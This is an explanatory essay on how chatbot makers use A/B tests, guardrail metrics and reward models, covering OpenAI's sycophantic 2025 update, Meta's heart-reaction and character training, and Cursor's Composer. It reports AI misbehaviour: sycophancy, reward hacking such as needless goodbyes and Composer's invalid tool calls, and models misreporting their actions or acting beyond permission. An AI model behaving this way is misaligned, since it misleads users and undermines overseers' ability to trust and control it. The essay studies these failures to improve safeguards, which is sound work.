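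Airbnb's review ratings worked better as a counter-metric because guests gave them after staying in the home. Someone who asks ChatGPT whether to quit a job usually rates the answer before learning how quitting turns out. To catch flattery at that point, a company needs a measure that doesn't depend on whether the user is pleased. The company could, for example, show the model the same business plan twice, once as the user's own idea and once as a rival's, and compare the model's assessments.

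Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, had already developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were also studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on ChatGPT, but the company had not made this work part of its launch process.

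That left the expert testers as the only check that detected the problem, and accounts of their warning differ. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries were told that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found that the model did too much to validate users and keep them talking. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal objection, but the second suggests that OpenAI had a clearer warning than it later described.

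OpenAI rolled back to its late March version, which was also sycophantic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering, but OpenAI didn't want to go back further and lose the March gains in math, science and coding. A guardrail that compares each new model with the current one might have stopped the April update, but it would have allowed another model as sycophantic as the March version. When a behavior is already too common, the company needs a guardrail that sets a fixed limit or requires the new model to improve by a set margin.

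### Return visits as a reason to launch

Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported in the New York Times that the A/B test also measured whether users came back daily, which OpenAI's posts mention only as "usage patterns". OpenAI had made many versions of the April update and tested the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

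In early 2023, OpenAI began tracking how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who runs the product, said this was controversial because researchers had previously cared about impressive demonstrations and didn't see why usage mattered. By April 2025, the share of people who returned each day or week had become an important measure.

OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said the company looks at whether people return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". As with Bing's sessions per user, this reasoning is sound for someone who wants a fact or a piece of code, but less convincing for someone who comes back for reassurance.

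OpenAI had some evidence on this point before the update. With a team at MIT, it surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't show that ChatGPT caused those outcomes, since unhappy people may also use it more. Some employees also thought the study was too small and poorly designed. The researchers suggested encouraging people to take breaks during very long sessions, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't act on the idea for months.

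After withdrawing the April update, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Retention would be convenient to measure, but it would be a poor guide to satisfaction if users return for the flattery. Asking users weeks later whether they regret following the chatbot's advice would take longer but be more useful.

In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Outside experts judged it safer, but some users found it cold. In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling employees that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users and that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that his message linked to a list of goals that included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. This goal gave teams a reason to favor a warmer chatbot,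 and sycophancy is one of the easier ways to make a chatbot seem warm, but that doesn't prove OpenAI gave up any safety to reach the goal.

### Selecting for retention

A company can optimize a chatbot for retention without using retention as a reward. If it launches only the updates that bring more people back, the released models will drift toward whatever has that effect. Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 or 0 similarly keeps the changes that earn a 1 and ignores the rest.

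A chatbot can bring people back by giving better answers, but also by agreeing with everything they say, ending each reply with another question, or hiding its uncertainty so that they don't try a competitor. An A/B test that measures only return visits doesn't show which of these caused an increase.

A single A/B test puts little pressure on a chatbot's behavior, though. A decision to launch or not gives at most one bit of information about what users respond to, and choosing the best of eight versions gives at most three. A training run can use scores for many thousands of responses, so A/B tests have probably shaped chatbots much less than training has. A/B tests also can't create a new kind of flattery, because engineers only use them to choose among behaviors that the tested versions already have.

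The effects of repeated choices add up. Suppose versions of a chatbot vary in how flattering they are and how often people return to them, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two. If both are normally distributed and the A/B test measures return visits perfectly, the version with the most return visits out of five will on average be about 0.6 standard deviations more flattering than a typical one. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. Five updates chosen this way, each built on the last winner, would add almost three standard deviations.

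Selecting models by A/B test is also more dangerous when training favors the same behavior as the test. If the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback did make the April candidates more flattering, a test that favored approval and return visits was poorly suited to correct the problem.

In September 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy Statsig, a company that makes A/B testing software. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI buys software testing startup Statsig for $1.1B* (2025) describes the deal as partly a way to hire Statsig's staff. According to OpenAI's *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* (2025), the software already played "a central role in how we ship and learn quickly". Statsig's founder took charge of product engineering for ChatGPT and for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. More tests mean more rounds of selection, but the same software can also track guardrails,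 and the purchase doesn't show which metrics can stop a launch.

### Behavior tests that can stop a launch

In its May 2 post, OpenAI promised to change that list by adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process and treating problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a release, even when the A/B results were good. It had already monitored some of these, but not as conditions for launch.

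The company also said it would block launches based on expert judgment when it had no good measurement. This would have helped in April, but it is hard to apply consistently. A tester's feeling that something is off has no margin, and a product team under pressure can easily dismiss it. OpenAI would need to record such warnings and check how often they are right.

By September 2026, OpenAI was applying some of the gates earlier. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra, describes a blocking alignment evaluation before employees use a model internally. OpenAI also ran a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

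As with sycophancy, OpenAI added another test after a failure, this time an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company paused some training for two weeks to improve isolation, monitoring and alignment training. It then built an evaluation of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what it was allowed to do. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. Tests added this way protect well against repeats of past failures but may miss the next unexpected behavior.

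The gates soon stopped a major release. OpenAI had planned to put a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, into ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026, but dropped the release over concerns that researchers had raised in internal tests, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. However, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal that it was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken and more prone to continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) calls it a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release for safety reasons.

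This was the kind of guardrail decision OpenAI failed to make in April 2025, since a gain in capability did not make up for a loss on a protected measure. But a sycophantic model that users love would be harder to reject, because deception and unauthorized actions can do obvious damage and customers have reason to dislike them. The decision also came too late to save the cost of training. OpenAI said it would work on making future models safer.

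### Measuring sycophancy in real conversations

A guardrail on sycophancy needs a measurement that works on ordinary conversations, and Anthropic has published one. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled one million conversations with Claude and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automated classifier then judged whether Claude was willing to disagree, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly.

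It found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Claude was sycophantic 18% of the time when people pushed back against its answer, compared with 9% when they didn't. A model can therefore give a frank first answer and still give in later, which a test of single questions would miss.

Anthropic's researchers used the results to write artificial relationship scenarios for training, based on the ways people push back. The model answered each scenario twice, and another copy of Claude graded the answers against Anthropic's written principles. The researchers then tested the new models on real conversations in which older versions had been sycophantic. The new models had to continue each conversation as if they had written the earlier flattery, which makes it harder to change course. In relationship advice, Claude Opus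 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6.

The test used conversations that people had shared with Anthropic by pressing Claude's thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. OpenAI had treated a thumbs-up as a sign of a good answer. In this test, the ratings were only a way to collect conversations, so a flattering answer got no credit for pleasing the user.

An A/B test could use the same measurement as a guardrail. Suppose a company will accept a rise in sycophancy of at most one percentage point from Anthropic's 9%. By the sample size formula used for Spotify, with a 5% error risk and 80% power, the company needs about 10,000 guidance conversations for each version. About 6% of Claude conversations ask for such guidance, so the test needs around 170,000 conversations of all kinds per version, which a popular chatbot could easily supply. A separate one-point guardrail for relationship advice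 would need about 3.2 million conversations per version, because those conversations are rarer and their sycophancy rate is closer to 50%, which makes the rate harder to measure precisely.

The weak point is that Anthropic used Claude both to grade the training answers and to detect sycophancy, so the grader and the classifier may overlook the same subtle flattery. Training would then reward that flattery and the guardrail would miss it, much as OpenAI's A/B test gave good results for behavior that the reward based on thumbs ratings had encouraged. Anthropic's researchers checked a small number of the classifier's results by hand, on conversations that users had allowed them to read. They also caution that many things change between models, so they can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data. A company that trains against a model judge of this kind would need people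 to keep checking new samples of conversations, including ones the judge had passed.

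## Meta AI's Love reactions: fixed reward weights compared with a constraint

Anthropic used thumbs ratings only to collect conversations for study. Meta trained its chatbot directly on a similar signal, the heart that users can leave on a reply, and tried two reward weights. Han and colleagues reported how hearts, helpfulness and safety changed at each weight, so we can use their results to compare the decisions that a guardrail and a weighted sum would have led to.

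### Why Meta chose hearts

Users of Meta AI can press and hold on a reply to leave a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. Only about one message in a thousand gets one, but Meta AI has enough users for that to provide plenty of data. A heart is also easy to interpret as approval, and it correlates with retention. Han and colleagues compared people's reactions on their first day with whether they were still active in the second week, controlling for how much they had used the assistant on day one. A heart ratio 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. The same increase in the thumbs-up ratio was associated with 5% higher odds, and in the thumbs-down ratio with 7% lower odds.

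People who already like the chatbot may both leave hearts and come back, so this correlation doesn't show that hearts make people stay. Even if they did, the effect in Meta's experiment would be tiny. The strongest version of the training raised hearts from 0.1% of messages to 0.128%. If the ratio in the regression means hearts per message, that rise would improve the odds of staying by about 0.02%.

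### A reward model that predicted live reactions

The reward model, P[Love], was trained on a million examples, one in ten of which had a Love reaction. Given one new reply with a Love reaction and one without, it scored the first higher about 85% of the time. It showed little bias toward long replies but was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. It also gave justified refusals lower scores, because people rarely leave a Love reaction when a chatbot refuses a request. Filtering the data barely reduced this problem, so Meta relied on a separate safety reward to offset it.

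Han and colleagues then used P[Love] to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot on their answers to the same 10,000 prompts. The versions' average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in Love reactions that Meta had measured when it A/B tested them. The researchers concluded that the score could help decide which models to release, alongside checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

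However, none of the ten versions had been trained to earn Love reactions. If all ten said goodbye in 0.7% of their replies, an error in how P[Love] scores goodbyes would shift their averages about equally and leave the correlation nearly unchanged. Training on P[Love] can exploit that error because it reinforces whatever raises the score.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) build this problem into their definition of reward hacking in *Correlated Proxies*. They call a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the true goal under some base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on that proxy does worse on the true goal than the base policy. They found reward hacking in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood sugar control, and in language model training. In each case, the correlation held before training and broke down afterward.

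At Meta, P[Love] mostly predicted real hearts. The average score rose by 18% in the moderate version and 33% in the aggressive one, while real hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because hearts were far more common in the training data than in live traffic, but the version with the larger increase in score also had the larger increase in hearts. As with OpenAI's thumbs ratings, the link between users' approval and a good conversation was weaker.

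A score can also work well for choosing between replies but badly for training. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues studied Ash, a mental health chatbot, in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026). They combined 26 predictions about users, such as whether they would gain an insight, complain or return, into one score with hand-chosen weights. In conversations with simulated users, choosing the highest-scoring of 64 replies reduced complaints by 0.3 percentage points. Training a model on the same score with GRPO raised complaints by 0.8 points and lengthened replies from 116 words to 253 without adding much content.

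Zhu and colleagues released a model with more limited training, using pairs of its own replies ranked by the score. In a three-week live test with about 6,700 users in each group, seven-day retention rose by 2.6 points, and appreciation and insight also improved.

### The three-arm live test

Han and colleagues started from a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and trained three models that differed only in the weight on P[Love], the predicted probability of a Love reaction. All three gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3. During training, the model wrote four replies to each prompt and learned from the best one, with a KL penalty. Each reward had its own set of prompts. P[Love] scored replies to messages from real users, while the helpfulness model scored replies to other prompts, so a reply could score high on P[Love] without also having to be helpful.

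| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts, live test | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 (−4.6%) | 1.28 (−16.3%) |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The most visible change was a more cheerful tone. Love reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The aggressive model also repeatedly wrote goodbyes to people who had typed gibberish or just "ok". Both models trained for Love reactions wrote about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

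According to *CharacterFlywheel*, people often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, and Meta's engineers later found the same habit with thumbs-up. In the training data for P[Love], a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average message to have a heart. The goodbye may not have prompted the heart, since both tend to come at the end of a pleasant chat, but the reward model could not distinguish correlation from cause.

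If responses with a goodbye were still twice as likely to receive a Love reaction, the extra goodbyes would account for only about 2 percentage points of the aggressive model's 28-point gain. Most of the rest probably came from the warmer tone. Meta could therefore have suppressed the goodbyes and lost few Love reactions.

According to the paper, the moderate model showed no visible reward hacking because it didn't repeat its goodbyes. But its use of "bye" rose about 60% as much as the aggressive model's, while its hearts rose about a third as much. In one of the paper's examples, a user greets the chatbot, and the reply that scored higher for hearts says it was nice chatting and wishes them a wonderful day.

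### How certain is the 9.7% gain?

Each group in the live test supplied at least a million prompts, which meant roughly 1,000 hearts for the baseline. Han and colleagues calculated a 95% confidence interval of 0.7% to 19% for the moderate model's gain, with a p-value of 0.034. The calculation treats every prompt as independent, but Meta randomly assigned users, and each user may send many prompts. Some people leave hearts often and others never do, so a million prompts contain less information than they would if each came from a different person.

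Deng, Knoblich and Lu (2018), in *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics*, give a formula for a simple case. If every user sends $m$ prompts and the correlation between one user's prompts is $\rho$, the true variance is the naive one multiplied by

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

The 9.7% gain would no longer be significant if the variance were 17% larger than Meta assumed. With ten prompts per user, a within-user correlation of 0.02 would increase the variance by that much. The 28% gain would remain significant unless the variance were about nine times as large. The size of this error depends on the data, but *Confidence intervals for AB-test* (2015) shows that it can be serious. In 500 simulated tests of two identical systems, treating each display as independent produced significant differences much too often.

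The live comparison also covers only Love reactions. Han and colleagues chose this signal partly because it correlates with retention, but they don't report whether retention changed.

### The same three models under a limit and under weights

Suppose Meta must release one of the three models and sets a guardrail that the helpfulness score can fall by at most 5%. The aggressive model fails, but the moderate model passes and earns more hearts than the baseline, so Meta releases it.

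Now suppose Meta adds up the two changes instead, with a weight $w$ on helpfulness:

$$S=\Delta_{\text{hearts}}+w\,\Delta_{\text{helpfulness}}$$

The result depends on $w$:

| Weight on helpfulness | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | +5.2 | +11.7 | Aggressive |
| 1.8 | 0 | +1.5 | −1.4 | Moderate |
| 2.5 | 0 | −1.7 | −12.8 | Baseline |

The moderate model wins only if $w$, the value Meta places on a point of helpfulness in points of hearts, is between about 1.55 and 2.13. Compared with the baseline, the moderate model gains 2.13 points of hearts for each point of helpfulness lost. The aggressive model gains another 1.55 points of hearts for each further point lost. The paper's text rounds the losses to 4% and 16%, which widens the range to 1.5 to 2.4. At a weight of 2.3, this rounding changes the winner from the baseline to the moderate model.

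There may be no such weight. If the moderate model's true gain in hearts is below 7.8%, the aggressive model gains more hearts per point of helpfulness lost, and every weight selects either the aggressive model or the baseline. The confidence interval for the moderate model's gain starts at 0.7%, so this is quite possible. The 5% limit would still select the moderate model as long as that model had any real gain.

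As with the accuracy floor in the first section, Meta can set this limit without deciding what a heart is worth. The limit doesn't have to be precise, since anything from 4.6% up to just under 16.3% leads Meta to release the same model. But much of this tolerance comes from having only three models. With a hundred models at closely spaced weights, a small change in the limit could change which one Meta released.

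The example also doesn't show that 5% is the right limit. A limit of 4% would have kept the baseline. Laidlaw and colleagues object that constrained reinforcement learning merely moves the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying constraints. They have a point, since the company also has to decide what to constrain. If Meta had allowed safety violations to rise by at most one percentage point, both models trained for hearts would have failed, because their violations rose by 1.4 and 1.3 points. The paper doesn't report how precise those rates are, so the rises could be due to chance.

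### Weights during training

When we choose among three finished models, we use the limit as a launch gate. The weight $w$ in that choice is different from the training weight, which Meta set to 0.1 or 0.3. Han and colleagues found a workable training weight by training several models and comparing them.

A training constraint could produce a different model from the one the launch gate selects. If Meta accepted a 10% loss of helpfulness, the gate would still select the moderate model, leaving more than half of the allowance unused. Constrained training would aim for a model between the moderate and aggressive ones. Linear interpolation between their results suggests that this model would receive about 18% more hearts than the baseline, but nobody has trained one to check.

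Training with fixed weights can go wrong even when every reward measures something worthwhile. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on math problems with equal rewards for correct answers, proper format and suitable length. Within five training steps, the average total reward rose from 1.45 to 1.97 while accuracy fell from 26% to 9%. The model had learned to give short, well-formatted wrong answers, because format and length were easier to improve than mathematics. Similarly, a chatbot may learn a friendly tone more easily than it learns to give better advice.

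Changing a reward's weight doesn't always change the model's behavior much. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for correct math answers and for staying under a length limit. When they cut the weight on length to three-quarters or half, the share of overlong answers on AIME, a difficult math competition, moved by at most 1.3 percentage points. It rose clearly only at a quarter of the weight. An engineer who halves a weight and sees almost no effect could wrongly conclude that there is no tradeoff.

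Zhu and colleagues had to choose 26 weights. They mention a possible next step, which is to improve retention under a constraint that limits the harm to other behaviors.

### What a 5% loss of helpfulness means

The helpfulness score comes from a reward model trained on pairs of replies. Only the difference between two scores affects the reward model's predictions, so the score's zero point is arbitrary and percentage changes in it mean very little. If every score were 4 points higher, the reward model would predict the same preferences, but the aggressive model's drop in helpfulness would shrink from 16.3% to 4.5% and it would pass the guardrail. If every score were 1 point lower, the moderate model's drop would be 13% and it would fail.

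A limit on the difference avoids this. By the preference formula in the first section, a reply scoring 0.07 points below the baseline's has a 48% chance of being preferred, and one scoring 0.25 points below has a 44% chance. Meta could require a new model to win at least 47% of comparisons with the old one. People can understand that limit, and annotators can check it on a sample of real replies. The win rate would also show that the moderate model lost little helpfulness, if the average score is a fair guide.

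All these figures come from the reward model's scores on a fixed set of prompts, so they don't show how helpful live users found the three models.

### Would a helpfulness condition stop the goodbyes?

Han and colleagues suggest rewarding Love reactions only when the helpfulness score is high. They expect this to allow a goodbye when the user wants to leave and to block repeated goodbyes.

Meta's training method could accommodate a constraint. It is based on an optimizer from *The Perfect Blend* (Xu, Helenowski and colleagues, 2024), designed to discard replies that break a constraint before ranking the rest by reward. Meta would have to run the helpfulness model on the replies to the heart prompts as well. If all four replies to a prompt failed, the optimizer could use a prepared baseline reply that met the constraint, or skip the prompt.

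There is evidence that such conditions work better than weights. When Liu and colleagues began rewarding short answers only if they were correct, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. But a computer can check a math answer exactly, whereas Meta would have to rely on another model's helpfulness scores.

A fixed threshold on that opinion would also be unreliable, because Xu and colleagues warn that raw reward scores from different prompts may not be comparable. These scores are invented:

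| Prompt | Baseline reply | New reply | Passes a threshold of 1.0? | Chance of beating the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A greeting | 2.0 | 1.2, an early goodbye | Yes | 31% |
| A hard coding question | −0.9 | −0.5, a better attempt | No | 60% |

The threshold rewards the needless goodbye and rejects the better answer. Xu and colleagues instead compare each reply with a baseline reply to the same prompt, as in the last column. Requiring the new reply to have at least a 45% chance of beating the baseline would get both cases right.

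Even then, the condition may work least well on unclear prompts, where the repeated goodbyes were most common. A helpful answer to gibberish is hard to define, so the helpfulness model may score a goodbye about as highly as a clarifying question. The condition would also allow a good answer followed by an unnecessary farewell. It would probably stop goodbyes that replace an answer, but not the general tendency to end conversations.

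A more direct guardrail would limit how often the chatbot ends a conversation before the user is finished. A classifier could detect this in each reply, so Meta could use the guardrail in training and then measure it in the A/B test. Counting the word "bye" would take less compute, but it would miss the reply that answered a greeting by wishing the user a wonderful day.

### Cursor's coding model

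Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trains its model Composer on live feedback much more often. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor collects users' responses to the current model, turns them into rewards, updates the model and tests it. If the tests show no significant decline, Cursor releases the new version. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

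Composer learned two ways to get around its rewards. In one, it made invalid tool calls, such as a broken command to read a file, on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid calls, so Composer avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

Composer's other trick was to ask for clarification instead of making a risky edit. This avoided a penalty because part of the reward depended on the edits it made. Without a fix, the share of replies with edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

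Jackson and colleagues argue that it is harder for a model to cheat undetected in live training, because real users have work to finish and notice when the model doesn't help. This argument is more convincing for code than for conversation. A programmer soon deletes a bad edit, but Meta's users gave more Love reactions to a model that was also saying more needless goodbyes. Cursor discovered Composer's excessive questions through monitoring, so it still needed a metric outside the reward.

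Small losses also compound faster at this pace. A five-hour cycle allows up to 33 releases a week, so an undetected loss of 0.1% in each would add up to about 3%.

Meta's models asked too few questions, so a guardrail that only prevented a fall in questions would have helped Meta. It would not have helped Cursor, whose Composer model asked too many. For a behavior like asking questions, a company needs both a lower and an upper limit, preferably set separately for clear and ambiguous requests.

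## Meta's chat characters: a limit on the reward model's own score

Cursor needed an upper limit on how often its model asked questions, whereas Meta set one on the reward model's score, which its training was meant to raise. Meta did so while developing the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* describes fifteen versions of the language model behind these characters, all built on Llama 3.1. Seven came before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after it.

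### Breadth and depth

People use the characters mainly for entertainment and company, so Meta trained them to be engaging. It tested each version after the launch in a seven-day A/B test, usually with 10% of traffic in each group, and judged it by two success metrics:

$$\text{breadth}=\text{average over all users of}\;\frac{\text{days active}}{\text{days in the test}},\qquad \text{depth}=\frac{\text{total use}}{\text{number of users active at all}}$$

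Total use can be the number of messages sent, for example. Depth covers only people who used the characters during the test, so it can rise when lighter users leave. Suppose 20 users send 50 messages each and 20 others send 10 each, for a depth of 30. If a new version drives away half of the lighter users, depth rises to about 37, even though total messages fall by 8%. Breadth would also fall, so it is good to read the two together.

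Six of the eight versions raised both metrics. The largest gain in breadth was 8.8% and the largest in depth 19.4%. Some of the gains came from new features, such as image generation in version 9, which by itself raised breadth by 1.7%, nearly all of that version's gain. The characters also got better at staying in role, with the share of replies that broke a character's instructions falling from 26.6% to 5.8% between versions 2 and 8.

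### What went wrong with version 12

Meta trained its main reward model on the choices of annotators, who compared two replies and picked the more engaging one. Before each A/B test, the engineers calculated a win rate, the share of prompts where the reward model scored the new version's reply above the old version's. They calculated it separately for conversations with real users and for internal conversations with contractors and staff.

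| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.38% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.73% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.09% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.47% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.12% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.41% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

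Version 12 had the highest win rate of any version on user traffic, yet people used it less. Depth fell by 2.9%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.2% to 5.6%, and breadth hardly changed. On internal traffic, the reward model scored version 12 below its predecessor more often than above it. Meta's engineers concluded that training had overfitted to the user conversations behind the reward model and pushed the chatbot toward replies that the reward model couldn't score reliably.

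This is overoptimization, which *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) measured in an artificial setting because collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much. A "gold" reward model stood in for human judges, and a second reward model was trained on its labels. As further training raised the second model's score, the gold score eventually fell.

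As a safeguard, Meta also trained a reward model of a different design, which reads both replies together before choosing one. That model favored version 12 on 66.8% of user prompts, so the safeguard didn't help. Both reward models had learned from the same preference data, so they could make the same mistake.

The reward model had also overestimated improvements before the launch, when annotators compared each new version with the last. They preferred the new version between 50.2% and 52.5% of the time, while the reward model's win rates were between 53.6% and 57.6%. On average, its margin over 50% was about five times as large as the annotators'. Meta reports no such human comparisons for later versions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends checking a finished system against human judgments that weren't used in training. Such a check might have given Meta a warning about version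 12 before any user saw it.

The paper also blames version 12's heavy use of emojis, but its figures don't support this. Version 12 used an emoji in 16.7% of replies to the test prompts, compared with 20.2% for version 10, which did well.

### The 65% rule

After this failure, Meta decided to keep win rates below 65% and aim for 60%. It also treats a large gap between the user and internal win rates as a warning.

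The table supports the second part of the rule better than the first. Versions 11 and 14 also exceeded 65% on user traffic, and they produced the two largest gains in breadth. The paper says versions 13 to 15 kept to the limit, although version 14 reached 68.1%, and elsewhere it gives the limit as 70%. Version 12 stands out much more for its gap of 27 percentage points, since no other version had a gap above 11. A floor of 50% on the internal win rate would have rejected versions 8 and 12, the only two without a significant gain on either metric, and passed the other six. However, that floor was chosen with these eight results already known, so it may not work as well on later versions.

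A floor on a guardrail metric protects something the company values, such as correct answers, and far exceeding it is fine. A ceiling on the reward score used in training instead marks the point where the company stops trusting that score as a sign of quality, though a high score does no harm in itself.

They also need different responses when a model crosses them. If accuracy drops below its floor, training should push it back up. If the reward score rises above its ceiling, pushing it down isn't enough, because a model can lower its score by writing worse replies of any kind. Returning to an earlier copy of the model or collecting new preference data makes more sense.

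Like Spotify's margins, Meta's ceiling resets with every release, because the win rate compares each version only with the one before it. If one reward model scored eight successive releases and each beat the one before it 60% of the time, the scores would imply that the newest beat the original 96% of the time.

New data therefore matters at least as much as the ceiling. In live chats, the reward model trained on data up to September 2024 agreed with annotators on 61% of pairs from its latest batch, but on 50% of pairs from October, which is the level of chance. Meta retrained the reward model with each new batch. In a separate A/B test, training on prompts from conversations with the latest version produced 10.6% more depth than training on prompts from conversations with older ones.

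### Finding the point where a score stops helping

Meta inferred its ceiling from a handful of releases. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) located the turning point by experiment and then used it as a constraint. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to supply the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward measured how closely the model's words matched the line a person had written, and the other measured whether the line had the same purpose, such as asking a question. They used an average of six other statistics on wording and variety as a stand-in for true quality.

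When they trained on either reward alone, quality rose at first and then fell. They call the reward score at which quality peaks the proxy point. The two rewards are correlated, so raising one also moves the other, and the best pair of scores differs from the two separate proxy points. To find the best pair, they fitted a surface that predicts quality from both scores and took its highest point.

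They then compared several ways of using these scores in training:

| What training maximizes | Limit on each reward score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A weighted sum of the scores | None, only a limit on the KL divergence | Lower quality, and less stable in longer training |
| A weighted sum of the scores | At most the proxy point | Scores stayed below the limit, but training was unstable |
| Closeness to the original model | At least the proxy point | High quality, though one score drifted past its proxy point |
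| Closeness to the original model | Exactly the proxy point | Highest final quality |

The second method is the most obvious way to enforce a ceiling, but it trains the model to raise a score and hold it down at the same time, which can make the multipliers and scores swing back and forth. The last two methods avoid this conflict by making closeness to the original model the goal. The model still has to reach the required scores, but exceeding them does not count toward the goal.

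For a single reward, the best policy with an exact target has the same form as the best policy under the KL penalty in the first section, with the multiplier in place of $1/\beta$. Both methods therefore produce the same series of policies, and the target only determines which one is chosen. It can't distinguish good ways of raising the score from bad ones. In the first section's example, where flattery scored one point higher than a plain answer, a lower target would make flattery less likely, but it would do the same to a better answer with the same score.

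The stopping point has to be fairly accurate. With targets 10% lower, quality rose quickly but leveled off too soon, and with targets 10% higher, the model went past the useful range and quality suffered. Moskovitz and colleagues first needed several training runs to find the proxy points. They later searched within a single run of twice the usual length, which took much less computation.

Either way, somebody has to measure true quality during training. A company that can do this could stop training when quality begins to fall, but that works poorly with several rewards because they stop being useful at different times. The experiment was also small, and Moskovitz and colleagues chose their quality measure because it showed overoptimization. The experiment shows that a ceiling can help when overoptimization occurs, but not how often a chatbot company would face it.

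### Why the same score can mean different quality

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) got less encouraging results in a later comparison, reported in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. They tried the exact-target method on a chatbot with 7 billion parameters, again with a gold reward model in place of human judges. The constraint kept the training score near its target, but the gold score continued to change and reply length varied unpredictably. They conclude that the training score alone may not reveal when overoptimization begins. Their change to how the method limits its multipliers may have contributed to the instability.

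They found a better warning sign in the replies. Some contained words that, judging by the reward model's training data, were very unlikely at that point in the reply. When a reply contained no such words, the reward model and the gold model agreed about 76% of the time on whether it was better than the original chatbot's reply. When a reply did contain them, agreement fell to 58%. Two repeats of the experiment gave 72% versus 62% and 75% versus 59%. As training continued, the chatbot wrote more and more replies containing such words.

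Dai and colleagues' own method gives such words the lowest possible value during training and leaves the others alone. It restricts what the chatbot can write instead of limiting how high it can score, and it reached the highest gold score in their comparison. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) combines several reward models. This worked less well in Dai and colleagues' tests, probably because all of the models can overrate the same unfamiliar reply. The gap between Meta's two win rates for version 12 was a rougher warning of the same kind, showing that a high score in one set of conversations no longer meant a high score in another.

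### Why Meta didn't train directly on user signals

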